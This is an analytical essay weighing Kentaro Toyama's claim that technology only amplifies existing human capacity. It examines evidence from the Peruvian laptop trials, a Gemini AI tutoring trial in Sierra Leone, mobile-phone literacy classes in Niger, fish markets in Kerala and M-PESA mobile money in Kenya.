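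This evidence supports Toyama's claim about inequality, and it comes from a country where almost any school could get equipment. It gives less support to the idea that computers damage weak schools, because the harm Warschauer describes comes from neglecting other remedies. A school that received both computers and those remedies would avoid that harm.

Toyama's other source was the economist Leigh Linden, who had run randomized trials of computers in schools in India and Colombia. In Toyama's summary, computers helped when they supplemented a teacher's lessons and hurt when they replaced the teacher. A large program had little effect, apparently because teachers did not work the computers into their lessons.

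Linden compares two ways of using a computer, whereas Toyama's claim is about two kinds of school. Suppose that an hour with a competent teacher raises a pupil's score by 10 points and an hour with a computer raises it by 6. Adding an hour at the computer gains 6 points, while replacing an hour of teaching with it loses 4. But if the teacher never comes to work, the replacement gains 6 points. Replacing teachers should then do the most harm in good schools and might help in the schools that Toyama considered hopeless. He could answer that a school without teachers has nobody to keep the machines running or the children working, which is plausible but does not follow from Linden's results as he reports them.

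Later trials confirm that how schools use computers matters a great deal. In a 2024 paper, Cueto and colleagues report that programs that only hand out computers have generally shown no short-term effect on learning. Programs built around particular learning software have done better, especially after school and with extra hours of instruction. The paper's list of more positive results includes Linden's work in India and a 2019 Indian trial of the tutoring program Mindspark.

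These results count against the general claim that technology cannot improve learning in poor countries, but Toyama did not hold that view. They bear on his thesis only if they show which pupils gained. The average could have risen because strong pupils improved most, as he would expect, or because weak pupils caught up when the software taught them what their teachers had not. Some of the gain may also have come from the extra hours, since extra hours with a person might have improved learning too.

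### Ten years of laptops in Peru

Negroponte had cited Peru to support his claim that one could give children laptops and walk away. Peru's government chose many of the schools for its laptop program by lot. In *Technology and Child Development*, Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues (2017) studied 318 rural primary schools after 15 months. The program had raised the number of computers per student from 0.12 to 1.18, and children used computers much more, both at school and at home. The researchers found no evidence of an effect on math or language test scores.

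Fifteen months may be too short for teachers to learn to use a new tool. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025), in *Laptops in the Long Run*, therefore followed a separate group of 531 rural schools over ten years, 296 of which the lottery had assigned to receive laptops. They found no significant effect on academic performance, on finishing primary or secondary school, or on going to university. In the second-grade exams, their data rule out an average gain of more than 0.05 standard deviations. A gain of that size would move a middling pupil up by about two places in a hundred. The share of pupils who moved up a grade each year fell by about one percentage point from 87 percent.

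A survey of 140 of the schools in 2013 helps explain this. Peru had planned a 40-hour course for teachers in the program. About 63 percent of them reported some training, compared with 28 percent in the comparison schools, but their digital skills were no better. They used computers in class less than an hour a week more than other teachers. The children learned to operate the laptops well, scoring 0.4 standard deviations higher on a test of laptop skills. They did little better with ordinary computers, no better with the internet, and no better overall on tests of reasoning, vocabulary and memory.

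Negroponte was therefore right that children can master a laptop with little help, but wrong to expect their schooling to improve as a result, at least with the laptops Peru handed out. In his defense, he had spoken of a *connected* laptop, and these had no internet access. Cueto and colleagues cite research by Lakdawala and others in which test scores at Peruvian schools rose by 0.06 to 0.11 standard deviations within five years of the schools getting the internet. The schools weren't chosen at random, however, so something else about them may explain part of the rise. An experiment that gave children in Lima laptops with internet access at home found no short-term effect on achievement.

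The Peruvian result is what Toyama would have predicted for poor schools whose teachers had little training. It does not confirm his theory, because the trial included no strong schools, and the result would look the same if laptops did nothing for test scores anywhere. The evidence for harm is slight. In the 2024 version of the study, pupils in the program were about two percentage points less likely to finish primary school on time, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

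Two details in that version fit Toyama's account of inequality more closely. The delays were greater among children whose caregivers had less education, and the extra use of laptops for entertainment came mainly from poorer households. His evidence from telecenters had not shown such a difference in how rich and poor people use computers. Both findings are still weak support. The first breaks down by caregivers' education an effect that may not exist, and poorer children may have played on their laptops more because they had fewer other things to play with.

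### An AI tutor in Sierra Leone

A trial in Sierra Leone in late 2025 is a better test, because researchers measured students' ability beforehand and compared how much strong and weak students gained. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) describes the trial, which tested a feature of the AI model Gemini that guides students with questions and rarely gives them the answer. The trial covered 1,763 students in 48 math classrooms at 12 government-supported junior secondary schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned half of the classrooms to use Gemini in two of their four weekly math lessons for eight weeks.

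Teachers set the goals for these lessons, wrote the opening prompts, had students work in pairs on a shared device, and then led a class discussion. All the teachers had taken the same one-day course before the lottery, and many taught classes in both groups. Average scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary classrooms, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The researchers equate this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in poorer countries. The margin of error is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations.

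Students with higher starting math scores gained more, by about 0.2 for each standard deviation. If the relationship is linear, a student one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45 and a student one below gained about 0.06, with the estimated benefit reaching zero at roughly 1.3 below. Toyama's claim about inequality depends on this kind of unequal multiplier. The students had the same tool for the same lessons, so unequal access cannot explain much of the difference.

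The average gain is harder to reconcile with his advice. He had wanted the poorest countries to invest in people first, and had written in Boston Review that technologies for spreading knowledge "can wait". Sierra Leone is among the poorest countries, and qualified teachers are scarce there. Yet about 15 hours with a computer program produced a large improvement in its schools. Because these lessons replaced ordinary ones, the gain cannot be explained by extra instruction time, which complicates the after-school trials.

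Toyama could reply that the program supplied its own capacity. A local charity stationed a monitor at each school to charge the devices and fix technical problems, and the teachers prepared every lesson. The trial report describes the program as "not a technological fix" and the teachers' work as being as essential as Gemini. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) similarly describes the AI as extending teachers' reach, not replacing them. But teachers in both groups of classrooms had the same training, so the teachers alone cannot account for the difference. The way they used Gemini can account for it, and that includes the pair work and the planned discussions. Glennerster's question remains open because no group in the trial received the new style of lesson without the AI.

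The trial also does not show whether Gemini multiplied good teaching or made up for poor teaching. Researchers would have to compare its effect under strong and weak teachers to find out. In focus groups, teachers said that Gemini had widened their knowledge and shown them new ways to explain familiar topics. If they were right, Gemini was adding to the capacity that Toyama wanted to build first, though these are the impressions of fewer than two dozen teachers after eight weeks.

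*Teaching with Gemini* sets the goal of a tutor that helps the weakest students most, and says that better AI alone will not achieve this. It names motivation, digital skills and reading as the likely main barriers. Toyama had named much the same barriers in the telecenters. His remedy would be to teach the students to read first, whereas the paper describes plans to redesign the lessons and study which of the tutor's moves help students who start behind.

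## Mobile phones and the strongest counterexamples

Several of Toyama's critics saw mobile phones as the best evidence against him, because making a call takes far less skill than learning from a laptop and poor people were buying phones in enormous numbers without help from charities. In his Boston Review essay, Toyama wrote that the development community was "having a love affair" with mobile phones. There were more than 4.5 billion active accounts in 2009, and about 80 percent of the world's people lived within range of a cell tower.

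Toyama thought amplification could explain the benefits. Nearly everyone wants to talk and knows how to, so phones can amplify that desire and ability almost anywhere. But they also amplify wasteful and harmful desires. He described a rickshaw puller who earns a dollar a day and pays a large company to change his ring tone. He also cited Kathleen Diga, who had seen households in Uganda put talk time ahead of food and clean water, and the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who found men there offering phones in exchange for sex. In the 2011 paper, Toyama predicted that without large investments in people and institutions, phones would continue to favor the rich and powerful.

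That prediction fits awkwardly with his explanation. If nearly everyone can talk, differences in capacity should matter less for phone calls than for most things people do on a computer. His account of inequality is therefore most likely to fail for phones.

Critics also disputed Toyama's examples. Christine Zhenwei Qiang of the World Bank, writing in Boston Review, called it patronizing to lament that poor people pay for ring tones. The economist Jenny Aker noted that the Ugandan study Toyama cited on relations between men and women also found that people who shared phones gave preference to those in need, such as the sick.

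### Two thought experiments

In Toyama's thought experiment about capacity, a researcher and a very poor farmer each have 24 hours to raise as much money as they can for charity, each using only a computer with an internet connection. Toyama expects the researcher to raise far more because of education, contacts, self-confidence and organizing skills. Since both have the same machine, he attributes the difference to the people.

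But we would also expect the researcher to win if the computer's effect were additive. Suppose that without a computer the researcher could raise $1,000 in a day and the farmer $5, and that the computer adds $50 to each. The researcher still wins, by $1,050 to $55. To show amplification, Toyama would have to compare how much each person gained from the computer. The researcher would probably gain more, because raising money online means writing persuasively to people far away, but that depends on the task.

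Aker chose a different task in Boston Review, imagining that the reader and a rural farmer both receive money from their families by phone. The reader gets $500 a month, or 25 percent of income, and the farmer gets $10, or 80 percent of income. She granted that the reader does better in absolute terms but argued that "what matters is relative impact".

Her percentages measure the size of the transfers, not the benefit of the phone, since the families might have sent some of the money without it. Suppose instead that the service saves a tenth of each transfer in fees and travel. The reader then gains $50, or 2.5 percent of a $2,000 income, and the farmer gains $1, or 8 percent of $12.50. The income gap between them widens in dollars, but the farmer gains proportionately more. This counts against Toyama, who had written that technology makes the rich "proportionately richer". He could still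 point out that the farmer needs relatives with money to send, and that social ties are part of capacity.

### Literacy classes in Niger

Aker also cited her own research on a literacy project in Niger, where she wrote that women had much less education than men but learned faster with phones. Her explanation was that men could practice reading and writing when they traveled outside the village, while women had fewer such chances and so got more out of a phone. If so, the phones were making up for the women's lack of chances to practice.

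Toyama replied in Boston Review that the phones had supplemented an intensive eight-month program run by the charity Catholic Relief Services, and had magnified the charity's efforts. He thought it would be a serious mistake to conclude that phones alone improve literacy, and that the technology would be "useless" unless it supported an effective literacy program.

*Can Mobile Phones Improve Learning?* (Aker, Ksoll and Lybbert, 2011) describes the experiment, which covered 113 villages in two regions where close to 90 percent of adults could not recognize letters or numbers. Every village got classes for three hours a day, five days a week, over about four months in each of two years. In 58 randomly chosen villages, students also learned to make calls and write text messages, with one simple phone for every five students. The phone lessons took place during a weekly review class, so these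 students had no extra class time.

In the published article, Aker, Ksoll and Lybbert (2012) reported that test scores were 0.19 to 0.26 standard deviations higher in the phone villages than in the villages with ordinary classes. The advantage in math lasted at least seven months after classes ended, while the advantage in writing became too small to distinguish from chance. The evidence for Aker's claim about women was weaker. An early report, *ABC, 123* (Aker, Ksoll and Lybbert, 2010), gave stronger results for women, but the 2011 version found no significant difference between women and men, though its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

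Toyama was right that this experiment could not show what phones do without classes, but that means it also could not show that phones alone are useless. To find out, researchers would need four groups of villages: one with neither phones nor classes, one with phones only, one with classes only and one with both. Suppose that average scores are 0 with neither, 10 with classes only and 12 with both. If the average with phones only is 2, phones add 2 points with or without classes; if it is 0, phones help only where there is a class. The Niger experiment had only villages with classes and villages with both, so its results fit either possibility.

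Two results do suggest amplification. The phones did not significantly raise attendance overall, but they appeared to raise it in classes whose teachers had more education. Students in the phone villages were also more likely to call a hotline in support of the program, again mainly where teachers were better educated. The calls are weaker evidence of enthusiasm than attendance is, since these students had just learned to use a phone.

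Aker and colleagues' explanation of why the phones worked is harder for Toyama to accommodate. They concluded that the phones mainly motivated students, by making the skills taught in class more valuable. Texting was much cheaper than calling, so people who could write saved money. In another 2010 version of the paper, Aker and colleagues explain that the idea for the project came from illiterate grain traders who, to save this money, had taught themselves to read and write simple texts on their phones without classes. This is only an anecdote, and traders have more use for messages than most villagers do, but in their case a technology gave people a new reason to learn. Toyama tended to treat that kind of intent as something people must have beforehand.

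### Fish prices in Kerala

Dean Karlan, who otherwise agreed with Toyama, proposed an exception in Boston Review. He argued that some interventions "implement themselves, once set in motion". His example was technology that spreads information about prices, which does not depend on a motivated, well-intentioned charity, government or company. Karlan thought such cases might be rare but that people should look harder for them. Toyama's forum reply endorsed Karlan's call for evaluation but did not address the exception.

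The best-known evidence for it comes from Robert Jensen's *The Digital Provide* (2007), which Toyama had cited as rigorous. Jensen studied sardine fishermen in Kerala, in south India. At sea they could not find out prices on shore, and they could usually reach only one market before closing time, so they sold at the nearest beach. One morning in January 1997, eleven fishermen at Badagara found no buyers and dumped their catch, while 27 buyers at two other beaches within fifteen kilometers were about to leave without any fish.

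Mobile phone service reached three regions of the coast at different times, in January 1997, July 1998 and May 2000. Jensen's team surveyed 300 fishing units every week from 1996 to 2001, so he could compare how each region changed after it got service with how the others changed over the same period. Fishermen with phones began calling buyers at several beaches before they landed. In each region, about a third of them soon sold outside their local market on a typical day, though none had before. The gap between the highest and lowest price in a region fell from more than 7 rupees a kilogram to between 1.8 and 2.6. Before the phones, 5 to 8 percent of fishermen could not sell their catch on an average day, and afterwards almost all could. Profits rose by 8 percent on average and consumers paid 4 percent less.

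The same change followed the phones' arrival three times, which makes coincidence unlikely even though the phones were not randomly assigned. The owners of the largest boats bought phones first, as Toyama's account of access would suggest. However, Jensen found that owners of small boats without phones gained too, because when the local catch was large, boats with phones took their fish elsewhere and left buyers for the others. Someone looking only at what each user brings to a phone would miss this benefit to people without one.

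Srinivasan and Burrell (2015), in *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists*, give Toyama material for an answer. They did 80 interviews in Kerala in 2012 and saw no reason to reject Jensen's main result, but they asked why fishermen were free to act on the prices they heard. Historically, middlemen had lent boat owners money and then bought their catch at whatever price the middlemen chose. From the 1980s, fishermen's cooperatives offered alternative loans and hired auctioneers to get better prices. Owners of the biggest boats also borrowed from investors at several beaches, which gave them an auctioneer at each. Crews of smaller boats mostly kept selling at their home beaches.

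Karlan was right that no organization had to run a phone project in Kerala, but organizations had helped create a market in which a phone was useful. A fisherman who owes his whole catch to one lender gains little from learning that prices are higher at another beach. This supports Toyama's view that results depend on institutions, but Srinivasan and Burrell did not compare Kerala with a similar coast that had no cooperatives, so we can't tell how much the institutions mattered.

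### Poverty rates and parallel investment

Qiang made a broader claim than Karlan. She wrote that rapid technological progress had helped reduce absolute poverty in developing countries from 29 percent in 1990 to 18 percent in 2004. She also noted that the regions where information technology advanced fastest, such as East and South Asia, had grown faster than Latin America or Africa.

Aker objected that nobody knows what would have happened to poverty in Niger without phones, and the same objection applies to Qiang's falling poverty rate. Poverty might have fallen for other reasons, and growing economies can afford more technology. The objection also applies to Aker's own remark that countries with better telecommunications grow faster, and to Toyama's argument from American poverty. If the flat American rate counted against technology, Qiang's falling rate would have to count in its favor.

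Qiang's advice to governments is more useful. She described information technology as a "general-purpose technology", like the steam engine or electricity, which people need time and training to use well. She therefore wanted poor countries to adopt it while they built capacity, instead of building capacity first. Toyama's rule was to invest first in whichever was scarcer, technology or capacity.

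A simple example shows when each of them is right. Suppose that results equal capacity times technology, and that a country can afford four more units in total. If it starts with 2 units of capacity and 10 of technology, spending everything on capacity raises the result from 20 to 60, while splitting the money evenly raises it to 48, so Toyama's rule works better. If it starts with 10 units of each, spending everything on either one raises the result from 100 to 140, while splitting the money evenly raises it to 144, so Qiang's parallel investment works slightly better. They could both accept that technology multiplies capacity and still disagree about how scarce capacity is.

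### Sending money by phone

Nathan Eagle and Ignacio Mas defended phones as a way to move money. Eagle wrote in Boston Review that his students in Nairobi had built a system for nurses to report blood supplies by text. The reports stopped within about a month because a text cost a substantial part of a rural nurse's daily wage. When the system began paying senders with a little airtime, nurses reported every day. This gave Eagle the idea for his business, which pays people for small tasks by phone. He agreed with Toyama that such work rewards education and would not make an illiterate, isolated woman independent, but he thought even uneducated people could benefit from payment for socially useful activities.

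Mas described M-PESA, a Kenyan service that lets people store money in a phone account and send it by text. In Boston Review he gave four reasons for its success: a simple purpose that everyone understood ("sending money home"), some 20,000 places to deposit or withdraw cash, shopkeepers who helped new customers, and a trusted brand. He noted that none of these was technological, but denied that the technology was a "mere footnote". Because the system recorded each transaction instantly, customers could trust that their money had arrived.

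Toyama focused on the first half of this, replying that M-PESA amplified an existing custom of sending money to relatives in the countryside, and that wide adoption does not prove social value. Karlan had made the same point about adoption, using the example of a popular new way to smoke tobacco. Later research on poverty in Kenya therefore matters more than the number of users.

In *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, Suri and Jack followed Kenyan households from 2008 to 2014. They compared households that gained many M-PESA agents within a kilometer between 2008 and 2010 with households in the same area that gained few. From the differences in 2014, they estimated that M-PESA had lifted 194,000 households, or 2 percent of all those in Kenya, out of extreme poverty and that 185,000 women had moved into business or retail as their main occupation.

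The gains were larger in households headed by women, which had fewer assets and savings than others. Those with six more agents nearby consumed about 18.5 percent more per person, and their rate of extreme poverty was about nine percentage points lower. This is the opposite of what Toyama predicted for phones. Poverty and lack of schooling do not seem to explain the extra gain, since it remained when Suri and Jack controlled for education, wealth and bank accounts. They suggested that women might have faced tighter constraints before mobile money, or that it gave them direct access to money from relatives.

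Access also spread to the poor faster than Toyama's theory would suggest. In a reply to two critics of mobile money, published in Slate's *Reaching the Poor* (2012), Jack and Suri reported that M-PESA use among Kenyans living outside Nairobi on less than $1.25 a day rose from under 20 percent in 2008 to 72 percent in 2011.

The poverty estimate is less secure than a result from a lottery, because agents could choose where to open. Suri and Jack found little sign that agents had favored households with better prospects, but *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study* notes one exception, which is that more agents opened where more people already had bank accounts. Suri and Jack also lost track of 35 percent of the households outside Nairobi, though their main results held up under two checks for this. They measured the effect of living near agents, not of using M-PESA. M-PESA's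 dependence on a large network of people who took in and paid out cash partly supports Toyama, but that network grew up around the technology. In a country where 81 percent of people had no bank account when M-PESA started, the network and the technology together provided much of what bank branches would have.

### What would count against the claim?

Toyama answered Aker and Mas in the same way, writing that whenever technology seems to help, a closer look reveals "positive human intent and capacity already in place". If any wish and any ability count, no success can refute this claim, because nobody benefits from a phone without wanting something and being able to do something. The fishermen in Kerala wanted higher profits and knew how to fish, and the Kenyan women who went into business presumably had some talent for it.

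Finding that intent and capacity were present also does not show that they, rather than the technology, caused a gain. Suppose a fisherman earns 100 rupees without a phone and 108 with one. The extra 8 rupees require both the phone and the fisherman's skill, and if the two multiply each other, there is no sensible way to divide the 8 rupees between them. Toyama makes this mistake in his reply about Niger when he treats the charity's work as the real cause of gains that students in the same charity's ordinary classes did not get.

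Once researchers have measured capacity in advance, their results could support or contradict Toyama. He would be wrong about inequality if people who scored low regularly gained proportionately more than others, as households headed by women may have done in Kenya. He would be wrong about substitution if many adults learned to read in villages with phones but no classes. He would be right about institutions if phones failed to even out fish prices on coasts where lenders control the catch. Jensen's analysis implies this would happen, since he noted that cheaper information does not help sellers who are tied to one buyer.

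In his forum reply, Toyama wrote only that the "jury is still out" on phones. He did not name a result that would change his mind about them, as he later did for laptops.
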